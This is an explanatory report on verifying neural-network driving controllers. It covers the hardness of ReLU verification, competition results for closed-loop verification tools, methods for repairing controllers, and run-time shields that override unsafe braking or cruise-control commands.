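Prebet and colleagues also repeated the test with the braking lead car, this time checking the same condition at every control cycle. The first network, which had crashed in 99.6% of runs without the check, crashed in none with it. Its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5, close to the 17.6 it had earned in default traffic. The result was the same whether the check replaced a forbidden action with a fixed fallback or with the network's best permitted alternative.

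In tests with a braking lead car, the first network with run-time checks and the second network without them therefore look equally safe, and their rewards are similar (16.5 and 16.1). But the tests never reached the second network's 11,059 counterexample regions, where the checks would block its forbidden actions.

The mismatches weaken the guarantee here too. One of the two methods normally intervenes only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts, and the simulator departed from the model so often that the method would have been off in most states. The team therefore checked only whether a crash could still be avoided from the current state. They also had to widen the permitted speeds because the simulator sometimes produced values outside the specified range. The zero crashes are good evidence that the checks work in this simulator, but the proof does not strictly apply to it.

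### What other teams could show

The bookseller Schweitzer Online lists four other treatments of the case in the conference proceedings. One expresses the RSS rules in process algebra, a mathematical language for systems whose parts run at the same time.

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues kept the supplied agents and added a component that overrides dangerous actions (*Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*). They recorded 210 crashes in 400 runs without the component, 200 of them from agents deliberately trained to collide, and one crash in 800 runs with it. It happened because the car receives data only on the four nearest cars ahead, and vehicles in other lanes had taken up all four places until it was too late. Halving the response time to half a second prevented the crash.

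The supplied single-lane agent that was trained to drive normally never crashed in 100 runs, even without protection. It averaged only about 10 m/s over each 100-second run because it slowed to a stop whenever it detected no car ahead. Its lack of crashes is therefore weak evidence of safety, as with the agent that finished alone on an empty road.

Bombarda and colleagues also used a model checker, a program that searches a formal model for violations of a property. With it they proved, for instance, that their component commands "slower" whenever the gap is less than the RSS distance. The proof doesn't cover how the car responds to that command. If "slower" only lowers a target speed, as Prebet and colleagues report for these agents, the car could still accelerate. The evidence that the car avoids collisions comes from the simulated runs.

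Vu wrote the safety rules in B, a formal language for specifying software, and ran them alongside the agents in the tool ProB. Such rules can specify what each action should do as well as which actions are allowed. After "faster", for example, the speed should not fall by more than a small tolerance. A similar check for "slower" could have automatically exposed the fault that made braking increase the speed.

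In his later experiments, the agents could slow to a stop, and a new reward favoured speed more strongly. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 one-minute runs that ended without a crash.

| Agent | No rules | Fixed safety distances | RSS distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.0 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Higher collision penalty | 98.0 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Trained to collide | 0.5 | 23.9 | 98.7 |

The two sets of rules looked almost the same when tested with only the first two agents. The agent trained to collide revealed a large difference because it kept driving into rare situations that ordinary agents avoid. Adding such an agent improves a test with little effort, but it finds only the failures that it happens to cause. Vu presents the results as validation and says they are not a complete proof.

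FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* describes a safety check that runs at every control cycle. It goes through the agent's actions in order of preference and carries out the first one that keeps the time-to-collision with every other car at two seconds or more until the next cycle. This search is short enough to run while driving, and it prevented collisions in the team's simulations. But two seconds is not always enough time to brake. A car closing at 30 m/s on another that holds a constant speed needs a gap of 90 m to match that speed if it brakes at 5 m/s², and the rule lets it come within 60 m. The search also looks only as far as the next cycle, so it cannot guarantee that an acceptable action will exist then.

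Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025), in *On The Road Again (Safely)*, studied how well a driving agent copes with disturbances in its surroundings. They modeled the agent and the traffic in Stark, a tool for systems under uncertainty, and estimated the effect of the disturbances from samples. Sampling can estimate how gradually safety deteriorates, which a yes-or-no proof does not address, but it can miss rare failures.

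Only Prebet and colleagues searched a network's responses over the whole set of states that the safety proof covers. Their method found failures in a network that had passed every test. However, it needs the network's weights and a proved condition, and they applied it only to a single lane. The run-time methods can treat the network as a black box, and several handled three lanes.

Work has since begun to move beyond this simulator. Aoki, who helped develop the check based on a two-second time-to-collision, gave a keynote at ABZ in May 2026 titled *Practical Applications of Formal Methods to Automotive Systems*. He named Autoware, an open-source software platform for self-driving vehicles, as his group's current target.

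## How large a controller and how long a horizon can be verified?

Prebet and colleagues' second highway network has 32 hidden units, which is not unusually small for this field. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared closed-loop verification tools on 12 problems, and none of the controllers had more than 1,000 units or five hidden layers.

The difficulty of a proof depends on the number of units, steps and state variables, how quickly the over-approximation grows, and the arithmetic in the plant and the requirement. Two of those problems have controllers of about 500 units, four state variables and a horizon of 40 or 50 steps, but three tools verified one of them in 7 to 11 seconds and no tool verified the other.

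### On and off patterns

A ReLU unit is on when it passes its input through and off when it outputs zero, so a network of N units has up to 2^N on/off patterns. For each pattern the network is linear, and one linear program can decide whether any input with that pattern leads to a forbidden output. Checking every pattern of an 80-unit emergency brake controller could therefore take up to 2^80 linear programs, or about 10^24.

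*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of this work. Its verifier represents each unit by two variables, its sum and its output, and searches for a violation with the simplex method for linear programs. The two variables may temporarily break the ReLU rule. The verifier repairs these violations of the rule one at a time and only occasionally has to try a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately. The team proved properties of 45 experimental networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 units. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 units.

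### An NP-complete problem

For every known verification method, there are networks on which the running time grows exponentially with network size. The basic question is whether any permitted input gives a forbidden output, with both defined by linear inequalities. This question is NP-complete, meaning that a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer, and that a fast method for answering it would also give a fast method for every other problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

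Katz and colleagues stated this result in 2017, but both parts of their proof had gaps. A later version from Katz's team repaired the part showing that the question is hard, but not the part about checking a "yes" answer. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired both in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The original proof used a violating input as evidence for a "yes", without showing that one with a manageable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern, which takes N bits to write down and one linear program to check.

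To show that the question is hard, one turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and m clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and asks whether some choice of values makes every clause true. It is a classic NP-complete problem. The version below simplifies the building blocks that Sälzer and Lange describe. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the network computes two kinds of term:

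- For each variable, max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½). This is the distance between x and ½, and it reaches its maximum of ½ only if x is exactly 0 or 1.
- For each clause, 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c). Here a, b and c are the clause's three inputs, with 1 − x in place of x where the clause has "not". If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this term is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. It never exceeds 1.

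The output is the sum of these terms, so it can reach m + n/2 only if every term is at its maximum, which requires true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches m + n/2 would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

The verification problem is hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange prove that it remains hard when all the weights and constants are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value.

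### Few inputs make the problem easier

The construction needs one input for each variable in the puzzle, and hard puzzles have hundreds of variables. A brake controller that receives only distance and speed has two inputs, which limits the number of patterns that can occur.

Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of distance and speed. N lines divide a plane into at most

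1 + N + N(N − 1)/2

regions. For the 50 units in the first layer of the emergency brake controller, that is 1,276. Within each region, the 30 units of the second layer also switch along straight lines, which create at most 466 smaller regions. At most about 595,000 of the 2⁸⁰ patterns can therefore occur, and a computer can check that many linear programs.

The maximum number of regions rises quickly with more inputs and layers. A cruise controller with five layers of 20 units and three changing inputs (its own speed, the gap and the relative speed) could have up to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ regions. That is far below 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but still too many to list. A trained network may have only a small fraction of that number.

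Sälzer and Lange also point out that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU units, N, is bounded. This is less helpful than it sounds, because their argument still allows for 2^N patterns and treats that number as a constant.

NP-completeness therefore makes it very unlikely that any verifier is fast on every network, but it does not show that any particular brake controller is hard to verify. The result also covers only a single evaluation of the network, while the controller evaluates it at every time step of a drive.

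### Longer horizons

With a linear plant, k steps of the closed loop are equivalent to one ReLU network that contains k copies of the controller. For the learned emergency brake, whose loop contains 160 units, 60 steps give a network of 9,600 units. This network still has only two inputs, but it is very deep, and the number of linear regions can multiply with every layer.

A standard example of this growth is the tent map, which needs only one ReLU:

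x_next = 2x − 2 max(0, 2x − 1)

The tent map stretches the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length and folds it back on itself. After one step, x is a piecewise linear function of its starting value, with two pieces. After two steps the function has four pieces, and after 50 steps about 10¹⁵. A braking car is a far easier case, because a sensible controller brings different starting speeds closer together. When Tran and colleagues computed exact star sets for the emergency brake, the number of sets grew with time, but computing 50 steps took only eight times as long as it did with a single box per step.

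Keeping one box per step prevents the number of sets from growing, but the error then grows instead. Suppose each step adds 1 cm of error to the computed distance and multiplies the existing error by a factor λ. After k steps the total, in centimetres, is

(λ^k − 1)/(λ − 1)

or simply k if λ = 1. The table gives the error after 50 steps and after 128, the length of the emergency stop described at the start of the report.

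| λ | After 50 steps | After 128 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18 cm | 20 cm |
| 1 | 50 cm | 1.28 m |
| 1.05 | 2.1 m | 103 m |

The simulated car stopped 1.88 m from the obstacle, so a proof of that stop could succeed in the first two cases but not the third. The factor depends on both the car and the method. In the earlier small braking example, interval arithmetic computed a growing spread of speeds even though the actual spread shrank.

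More frequent commands also increase the number of steps to verify over a given time. One problem in the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues is balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a command every 0.02 s for 10 s, or 500 control steps. Most tools failed on it, and the researchers suggest that the number of steps is the reason. CORA succeeded only when the starting set was reduced to 40% of its original width in each of the four variables, leaving less than 3% of the original volume.

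Reachability over an unlimited horizon is undecidable in general. In 1995, Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya proved this even for simple hybrid systems, whose variables change at constant rates between discrete switches. Such a system can store a computer program's counters in its continuous variables. An algorithm that could always decide which states the system can reach could therefore also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

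Undecidability rules out a method that always finds a proof or a counterexample, but it does not prevent a proof for a particular system. For example, the braking invariant 2Bp ≥ v² covers a journey of any length because someone found an invariant set that suits this plant.

Verification is decidable for a ReLU controller and a linear plant over a fixed horizon, but it may take too long. Tran and colleagues describe a sound and complete method for such loops that verified only three of 17 controllers, which had 22, 32 and 82 units. When a controller had no violation to find, the method usually reached its one-hour limit.

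### More state variables

If a set of starting states is too large for one proof, the verifier can split it. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 100 parts for a car described by distance and speed, a million for two cars with brake lag (six variables), and a trillion for a quadrotor (12 variables).

Verifiers avoid most of this by splitting only where it helps. On the quadrotor problem in the 2026 comparison, six variables have a range of starting values. CROWN-Reach split four of these ranges, giving 1,024 parts, and proved the requirement in 58 minutes. CORA proved it in 33 seconds using polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting set one-hundredth as wide in each of the six variables, or a trillionth of the volume.

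The number of variables alone does not determine how much computation verification takes. A method that tracks how the variables depend on one another may not have to split at all.

### Nonlinear arithmetic

Solvers can check linear inequalities quickly even with thousands of variables, but polynomial ones take much longer. The standard exact method is cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides space into cells where no polynomial changes sign. It eliminates one variable at a time, and in the worst case each elimination roughly squares the size of the problem. At that rate, a problem of size 10 grows to 10,000 after two eliminations and to 10⁶⁴ after six. The worst-case running time is therefore doubly exponential in the number of variables.

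This explains why Teuber and colleagues' exact check was practical for cruise control, where it had only two unknowns. The same method becomes infeasible if a solver has to treat every ReLU unit as another variable.

Nonlinear arithmetic also appears to explain why proofs succeeded for the 500-unit controller that steers a simple vehicle model to a target, while the problem of verifying the one that docks a spacecraft with another remains unsolved. The spacecraft's plant is linear, but its speed limit depends on its distance from the target, and calculating speed and distance involves square roots of sums of squares. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this speed requirement. CORA's computed sets also grew uncontrollably, although its simulations looked stable. JuliaReach succeeded with half the range of starting speeds.

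The emergency-brake plant is linear and the cruise-control plant is nearly linear, so the plant dynamics make these braking problems easier to verify than most. A plant with tyre slip would be harder.

### Cruise control in 2019

Tran and colleagues trained four networks to replace a model predictive controller for cruise control and checked whether each would keep a safe gap for five seconds, or 50 steps, after the car in front began to slow. They divided the lead car's starting position, from 90 to 110 m, into ten ranges and verified each range separately on a laptop.

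| Layers × units | Time per range | Total time | Ranges proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 210–265 s | 38 min | 9 of 10 |
| 5 × 20 | 289–360 s | 51 min | 10 of 10 |
| 7 × 20 | 393–598 s | 80 min | 7 of 10 |
| 10 × 20 | 1,762–3,852 s | 7.7 h | 5 of 10 |

The total time rose by a third between 60 and 100 units, whereas time proportional to 2^N would have risen by a factor of about a trillion. The increase was steeper for the largest network, but it still took less than six times as long as the 140-unit one.

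The verdict for all the other ranges was "uncertain". The two largest networks had the most uncertain verdicts, but the smallest network had one and the 100-unit network had none, so more units do not always make a proof less likely. Each network drives differently, so the table cannot separate the effect of size from that of driving style. The analysis of the network was exact within each step, so the lost accuracy probably came from the plant's nonlinear terms and from how the method passed sets between steps.

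### Cruise control in 2026

A controller the same size as the second one, with five layers of 20 units, is now a standard problem in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. The starting ranges, five-second horizon and required gap are the same as in 2019. In 2026 all four participating tools proved the requirement for the whole range of starting positions. JuliaReach took 0.5 s, CROWN-Reach 2.9 s and CORA 3.2 s, compared with 51 minutes in 2019. The competition's 64-core server explains some of this speedup, but most of a thousandfold gain must come from better methods.

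The fourth tool, immrax, took only 0.12 s, but it verified a different system. It assumes that the network adjusts the acceleration continuously, while the other tools assume that each command is held for 0.1 s. A delay between commands can affect safety, and this assumption changed the result on a single-pendulum problem in the competition, where the other three tools proved the requirement and immrax found a violation.

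The table compares cruise control with three other problems from 2026.

| Problem | State variables | Hidden units | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | Proved by all four tools, 0.1–3.2 s |
| Steered vehicle | 4 | 500 | 50 | Proved by three tools, 7–11 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | Proved by two tools, 33 s and 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | Not proved |

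The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) covers the same 12 problems, with NNV as a fifth tool. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the four tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same problems as the year before. JuliaReach became two to three times as fast on several of them, including a double-pendulum problem on which its time fell from 40 minutes to 14. Cruise control with 100 units is now too easy to show much about the tools' limits, and Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and harder plants.

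### Splitting and bounding across time steps

CLIPPER, a method from September 2026 that *Closing the Loop* describes, extends branch and bound from isolated networks to the whole closed loop. It chains the controller and the plant together for all the steps and then works as follows:

1. Compute a box of possible states at each step. This pass is quick but loose, and it gives the range over which each nonlinear part must be bounded.
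2. Enclose each ReLU and each nonlinear term of the plant between two linear functions that are valid over its range.
3. Start from the quantity in the requirement, such as the gap after 50 steps, and substitute backwards through the steps until only the starting state remains.
4. If the resulting bound proves the requirement, stop. Otherwise, look for a counterexample.
5. If there is neither a proof nor a counterexample, split the problem in two and repeat the process for both parts.

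The substitution in the third step preserves the link between distance and speed that a box loses. Take the one-unit controller from the section on reachable sets, which brakes at max(0, v − d/4) and starts from 39 to 41 m and 9 to 11 m/s. If v₁ and d₁ are the speed and distance after the first half-second, the speed after the second is at most

v₁/2 + d₁/8

The box after the first step allows speeds up to 10.625 m/s and distances up to 36.5 m, so this bound is 9.875 m/s. No car has both of those values, however. A car still travelling at 10.625 m/s started at 11 m/s and is already down to 35.5 m. Substituting the bound v₁ ≤ v/2 + d/8 and the update rule d₁ = d − v/2 turns the expression into

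3(v + d)/16

which is at most 9.75 m/s, the exact maximum. If the requirement were a speed of at most 9.8 m/s after one second, the boxes would leave it unproved and the substitution would prove it without any splitting.

When splitting is necessary, CLIPPER can split the starting state, the state at any later step, or a ReLU unit into its on and off cases. It chooses the split that it estimates will most improve the final bound, based on how strongly the bound depends on that part of the calculation. Splitting a later state can help when the set widens partway through the drive, but each part then needs new boxes from that step onwards. On two test problems with 96 parts each, allowing later splits made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting state, but took 15 to 25% longer.

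CLIPPER never split a ReLU unit on any of the competition problems. Most of the error came from the plant. For the steered vehicle with the 500-unit controller, only seven units could still be either on or off after the first pass, which left at most 2⁷ = 128 on/off patterns instead of 2⁵⁰⁰. The exponential growth in the hardness proof therefore had little effect.

The CLIPPER paper compares its method with other tools on the cruise-control problem. It uses a discrete-time version of the plant, so these proofs do not cover the time between commands. The table lists the paper's verification times beside those from the competition.

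| Tool | Discrete time, CLIPPER team | Continuous time, ARCH-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 0.5 s | – |
| immrax | 10 s | 0.12 s |
| OvertPoly | 12 s | – |
| CORA | 60 s | 3.2 s |
| OVERTVerify | 111 s | – |
| CROWN-Reach | inconclusive | 2.9 s |
| JuliaReach | – | 0.5 s |

CLIPPER was the fastest in its own comparison, but three established tools did much better in the competition, where their developers chose the settings. The CLIPPER team had to modify CROWN-Reach to handle discrete time, and they ran CORA at a lower precision than its developers use because the usual setting crashed. The two columns also come from different machines. CLIPPER's advantage over OvertPoly and OVERTVerify is more convincing because both were designed for discrete time. Both translate the loop into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, and CLIPPER was at least 3.5 times as fast on every problem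 they could handle.

CLIPPER could not solve the quadrotor or docking problems. Its network analysis also settled very few cells for the camera-based emergency brake, which has a much larger network, even after 120 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The team expects the remaining cells to need splits on the controller's units, so the number of on/off patterns may matter again for networks of this size.

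### Why verified image classifiers can be much larger

Verifiers that check a network in isolation are applied to much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes problems based on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, whereas the learned emergency brake has 1,711. A typical task in the competition is to check local robustness, which means that the network still gives the correct answer when every pixel of one particular image changes by at most a small amount ε.

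Such large networks are manageable because the range is small. In the braking example, the unit's sum is v − d/4. Over a box 2 m by 2 m/s, the sum can differ from its value at the centre by up to 1.25, so the unit may be either on or off whenever the central value is within 1.25 of zero. If each side of the box is a tenth as long, the unit's state is uncertain only when the central value is within 0.125 of zero. When ε is small enough, most units in a large network are certainly on or certainly off, and the network is close to linear over the range.

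The network also runs only once, so no error returns through the plant to become part of the next input.

A local proof, however, covers only a single image and its close neighbours, and a benchmark might contain 100 such images. A brake controller needs a proof for its whole operating range. That range could be divided into small boxes of 0.5 m by 0.3 m/s, the size on which Tran and colleagues measured almost no error. Distances from 10 to 100 m and speeds up to 35 m/s would take about 21,000 boxes. At 2.1 s per step and 60 steps per box, their laptop would need about a month, or somewhat less without the losing set. This is feasible for two variables, but six variables with only 20 divisions each would produce 64 million boxes, and a standard colour image for VGG-16 has 150,528 inputs.

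Proofs over a whole input range exist for networks of moderate size analyzed in isolation. Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft collision-avoidance network always outputs "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The network had 300 units, closer to the size of today's verified controllers than to that of VGG-16.

### A smaller controller or a better verifier?

An engineer whose proof takes too long can shrink the controller, train it differently or wait for better tools. In the 2019 results, replacing the 200-unit cruise controller with the 100-unit one cut the total time by a factor of nine and turned five "uncertain" verdicts into proofs. Tran and colleagues did not report whether the larger network drove better. A controller that only turns a few measurements into an acceleration may not need 200 units, so a small network is worth trying first.

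Training can make an even bigger difference without changing the size. One problem in ARCH-COMP has two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle, both with two layers of 64 units. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the first. For the second, the training algorithm used whole sets of possible states instead of single points, which favours a controller whose commands vary little across each set. The times in 2026 were:

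| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 s |

CORA was thus about 180 times as fast on the second controller. This result comes from only one pair of networks, and Sasaki and colleagues do not compare how well the two drive. But the speedup is large enough that training on sets is worth trying for a brake controller, where smooth commands are desirable anyway.

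Controllers can also be quantised, so that their weights and signals take only a limited number of values. This suits cheap processors, but coarse weights alone do not make verification easy. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is hard even with three weight values. In 2021, Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved that checking a quantised network bit for bit is PSPACE-hard, which most theorists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems.

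For a brake with two inputs, coarse measurements help verification more than coarse weights do. If the controller receives distance and speed as 12-bit numbers, it distinguishes steps of about 2.4 cm and 0.9 cm/s and has 16.8 million possible inputs. A computer can evaluate a small network on all of them in about a minute and store the commands in a table, so the verifier no longer has to approximate the network. The car's real state still varies within each measurement step, and the verifier must compute how that range of states evolves under the car's dynamics. The highway networks have ten inputs, which at 12 bits each would give 2¹²⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to list.

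Quantisation also lets engineers verify the arithmetic that the car's processor performs. Most verifiers model exact real arithmetic, but the processor rounds. According to the VNN-COMP 2026 report, an input very close to the boundary of a property can count as a violation in one implementation and not in another. The organisers had to specify the software version and a tolerance to make such cases reproducible. A brake controller verified in exact arithmetic therefore needs a small margin for rounding, or a proof about the integers it computes with.

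Better verifiers have the advantage of not requiring changes to the controller. They improved results for the 100-unit cruise controller more than any change to the network did, but that took seven years, and from 2025 to 2026 the tools became faster without solving harder problems. A team that measures distance and speed directly can get a proof now by keeping the network small and training it with verification in mind. A network that brakes from camera images can't be made nearly as small, because it first has to find the obstacle.

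## What can be done when the proof fails?

A proof can fail because the brake controller can cause a collision, because the over-approximation is too loose, or because the starting set includes states from which no controller could stop the car in time. A failed proof therefore doesn't by itself show that the controller is dangerous. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it is worth finding the cause before changing anything.

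### Finding the cause

Lost starting states, from which no controller can avoid a crash, are the easiest to check for. Suppose the starting set covers distances from 35 to 45 m and speeds from 24 to 26 m/s, and the car can brake at up to 8 m/s². At 26 m/s it needs 42.3 m to stop, so it will crash under any controller if it starts 35 m away. No verifier can prove this set safe until someone removes the states with d < v²/(2b), where d is the distance, v the speed and b the maximum deceleration. If the plant has no such formula, one can simulate full braking from the doubtful states instead.

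Simulating the controller from the remaining states near the reported violation can reveal whether is has a fault. A single collision is enough to show one, provided the simulator agrees with the plant model, but a series of safe drives does not rule one out.

If there is no collision, the next step is to repeat the calculation more precisely where it failed. Kresse and colleagues automate this in ReachECO, their repair method for controllers with one fixed action per grid cell. Merging the boxes that fall in one cell saves time but can add states that no car reaches. Suppose one box holds cars 12 to 13 m from the obstacle at 12 to 13 m/s, and another holds cars 18 to 19 m away at 15 to 16 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s², every car in both boxes can stop before the obstacle. The merged box also contains a car 12 m away at 16 m/s, which would hit it.

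When a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats that step with the original boxes kept separate. If the violation disappears, merging caused it, and the verifier stops merging at that step for that cell. ReachECO also divides the time between two commands into ten segments. If it finds a violation there, it repeats the check with 100 segments before accepting the result.

Sometimes the reason a proof failed remains unknown. In one of the team's tests, a learned controller steered a car around two obstacles without a collision in 1,000 simulated drives, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO took 42 seconds to change the steering in 39 cells, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated drives almost never entered some of these cells, so the original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the over-approximation may have been too loose. The repaired controller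 is proved safe in either case.

### Going back to the mistake

The action just before a collision is often the wrong one to correct. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, receives a command every half-second and can brake at 8 m/s². Its controller coasts at 31, 21, 11 and 1 m from the obstacle, and the car crashes before the next command. The table shows what full braking from each of these points would have achieved.

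| Distance when full braking starts | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 m | Hits the obstacle at 19.6 m/s |
| 11 m | Hits the obstacle at 15 m/s |
| 21 m | Hits the obstacle at 8 m/s |
| 31 m | Stops 6 m short |

The controller's mistake was coasting at 31 m, three commands before the one that ended in the collision. Correcting only the last command would make the crash slightly less severe but would not prevent it.

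ReachECO finds the earlier command as follows:

1. Compute the reachable boxes forwards until one of them leads to a collision or into a region known to be lost.
2. Look for another action in that box that keeps the car safe for one step.
3. If there is none, go back to the box the car came from and look for actions that keep it safe for two steps. Keep going back, adding a step to the required safe period each time.
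4. Once every failure has a safe continuation, change the actions in the affected cells and resume the forward computation from the earliest step that the change affects.

In the example, the search fails at 1, 11 and 21 m but succeeds at 31 m, where full braking keeps the car safe for the required four steps. If every action from a box leads only to states known to be lost, ReachECO adds that box to the losing set, so later searches can stop sooner.

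Fixing two failures may require different actions in the same cell, so ReachECO keeps all the safe continuations it has found. A constraint solver then picks one action per cell so that the repaired controller satisfies every requirement and stays close to the original. If no such choice exists, the search goes further back. Kresse and colleagues prove that the method always terminates and that any repaired controller it returns is safe in the model. If the search tries every action, it also finds a repair whenever the verifier's over-approximation can confirm one.

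### Repairing five cruise controllers

The team used reinforcement learning to train five of its grid-based controllers on the two-variable cruise-control problem of Teuber and colleagues, then tested ReachECO on them. The starting set contained nearly all the states in which the gap was at most 100 m and closing, but braking could still prevent a collision. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time.

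The table compares it with other repair methods. "Commands changed" is the share of states in which the repaired controller acts differently from the original.

| Method | Losing set known? | Time | Commands changed | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8% | Yes |
| Retraining on failures, same controllers | Yes | 25 s | 97% | Yes |
| Retraining on failures, ReLU network | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% | Yes |
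| Local patches, ReLU network | Yes | 88 s | 1% | Not checked |
| ReachECO | No | 19 s | 13% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by reward, ReLU network | No | 47 s | 41% | No |

The local patches changed the fewest commands, partly because the ReLU network was safer before patching, but NCubeV could not check the patched network. Teuber and colleagues also used retraining to repair their cruise controller. Retraining can change a network's behaviour far from the failures.

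The team fine-tuned the controller with a reward based on the smallest gap so far in each drive. They ran the fine-tuning five times, for 200,000 steps each, and tested ten intermediate versions from every run. All of these versions still had collisions in simulations that started close to the losing set.

With the losing set known, ReachECO's repairs raised the mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861. The controllers crashed in 12 to 33% of 1,000 simulated drives before the repair and in none afterwards. A safe drive earned roughly 3,900 points and a crash incurred a 2,000-point penalty, so eliminating the crashes explains almost all of the increase. For the controller that crashed in 25.6% of its drives, replacing the crashes with safe drives would add about 1,520 points, and the actual increase was 1,503. The repair therefore seems to have left the quality of ordinary driving about the same.

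The 19-second result also depended on some prior knowledge, because the search tried only full braking as an alternative action. With 11 possible actions, a search without the losing set was infeasible for gaps of up to 100 m. For gaps of up to 30 m, the search took 163 seconds without the losing set, 29 seconds when ReachECO recorded lost states as it found them, and 3 seconds when the losing set was known from the start.

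These searches would be deeper for a real car. The plant allows decelerations of 100 m/s², so even the fastest car in the starting set needs only 1.4 seconds of full braking, or 14 commands. A real car braking at 8 m/s² and closing at 40 m/s from 100 m away can just avoid a collision, but it must brake for five seconds, or 50 commands. The extra depth matters little for braking in a straight line, because the formula for the stopping distance already gives the losing set, but it would matter for a plant with no such formula.

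The method needs a controller with a finite grid of cells, so it cannot repair an ordinary ReLU network directly. None of the test problems had more than four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider higher dimensions the most important remaining challenge. Long horizons are less of an obstacle when few repairs are necessary. For spacecraft docking, they proved three of their own controllers safe over more than 850 steps, in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no changes, and another needed them in only five cells.

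### Overriding unsafe commands

Another option is to leave the controller unchanged and check its commands while the car drives. A shield replaces any command that is not known to be safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes shields from safety filters, which change a command as little as possible, and from runtime assurance, which switches to a trusted backup controller.

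Suppose a car is 14 m behind another that holds its speed, and is closing at 12 m/s. The rear car receives a command every half-second and can brake at 8 m/s². The network gives its highest score to "idle". The shield calculates that idling until the next command would reduce the gap to 8 m, but the car would then need 12²/(2 × 8) = 9 m to match the lead car's speed, so it rejects "idle" and commands full braking. Half a second later, the gap is 9 m, the closing speed is 8 m/s and the car needs only 4 m to match the lead car's speed.

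If the network now chooses "idle" again, the shield allows it, because 5 m will remain and only 4 m is needed. The shield then overrides the network at each of the next two commands, and the car ends up 1 m behind the lead car at the same speed. By then the car has braked fully, coasted and braked fully again, which is safe but uncomfortable. A safety filter would have braked at only 1.2 m/s² in the first half-second, the least that keeps a collision avoidable, but the car would then have needed full braking until it reached the lead car's bumper.

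Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, built a shield from a cruise-control model that they had proved safe in KeYmaera X. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, uses two formulas generated by ModelPlex:

- The controller monitor decides which actions the proved model permits in the current state.
- The model monitor checks whether the last change in gap and speed agrees with the model's equations.

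While the observations match the model, the learner may choose only permitted actions. When they don't, it may choose any action, since the proof no longer justifies the restrictions. Fulton and Platzer prove that the car stays safe if the model is accurate, even during training, when an unrestricted learner would try dangerous actions.

They tested this with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that stores a table of values, one for every combination of state and action. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned controllers from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable.

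| Outcome | With the shield | Without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Lost the lead car by braking too often | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

The shield prevented every crash, but the car followed steadily from fewer than 4% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that the shield also made the car fall behind in fewer cases, but their figures show more than five times as many such cases with the shield as without it. One likely reason is that their model lets the car hold its speed only when both cars are equally fast. The learner also followed poorly without the shield, so the experiment is better evidence for the safety theorem than for how well a shielded car drives.

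In a second experiment, the gap shrank by two units at random in 5% of steps, a shift that the model does not allow. Three to seven of the starting states then led to crashes under the shielded controllers. In a further comparison, raising the probability of a shift from 5% to 50% increased the number of crashes from three to 41. Rewarding the learner for returning to states that fit the model reduced the 41 crashes to 34.

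Shields can also restrict a controller gradually. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) divides speed and distance into regions for a cruise controller assumed to be faulty. The regions determine which of five actions the controller may take: accelerate, cruise, decelerate, brake or stop. A shield that acts early can brake more gently than an emergency system that acts later. In a simulated parking manoeuvre from the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a shield responded to a collision risk sooner than a standard emergency brake and used the brake pedal less.

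### Handing over to a simpler controller

A shield with a single fallback action resembles an older design called Simplex, in which a complex controller drives until a monitor hands control to a simple, verified one. The difficult part is deciding when to switch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) names emergency braking as one possible safe controller.

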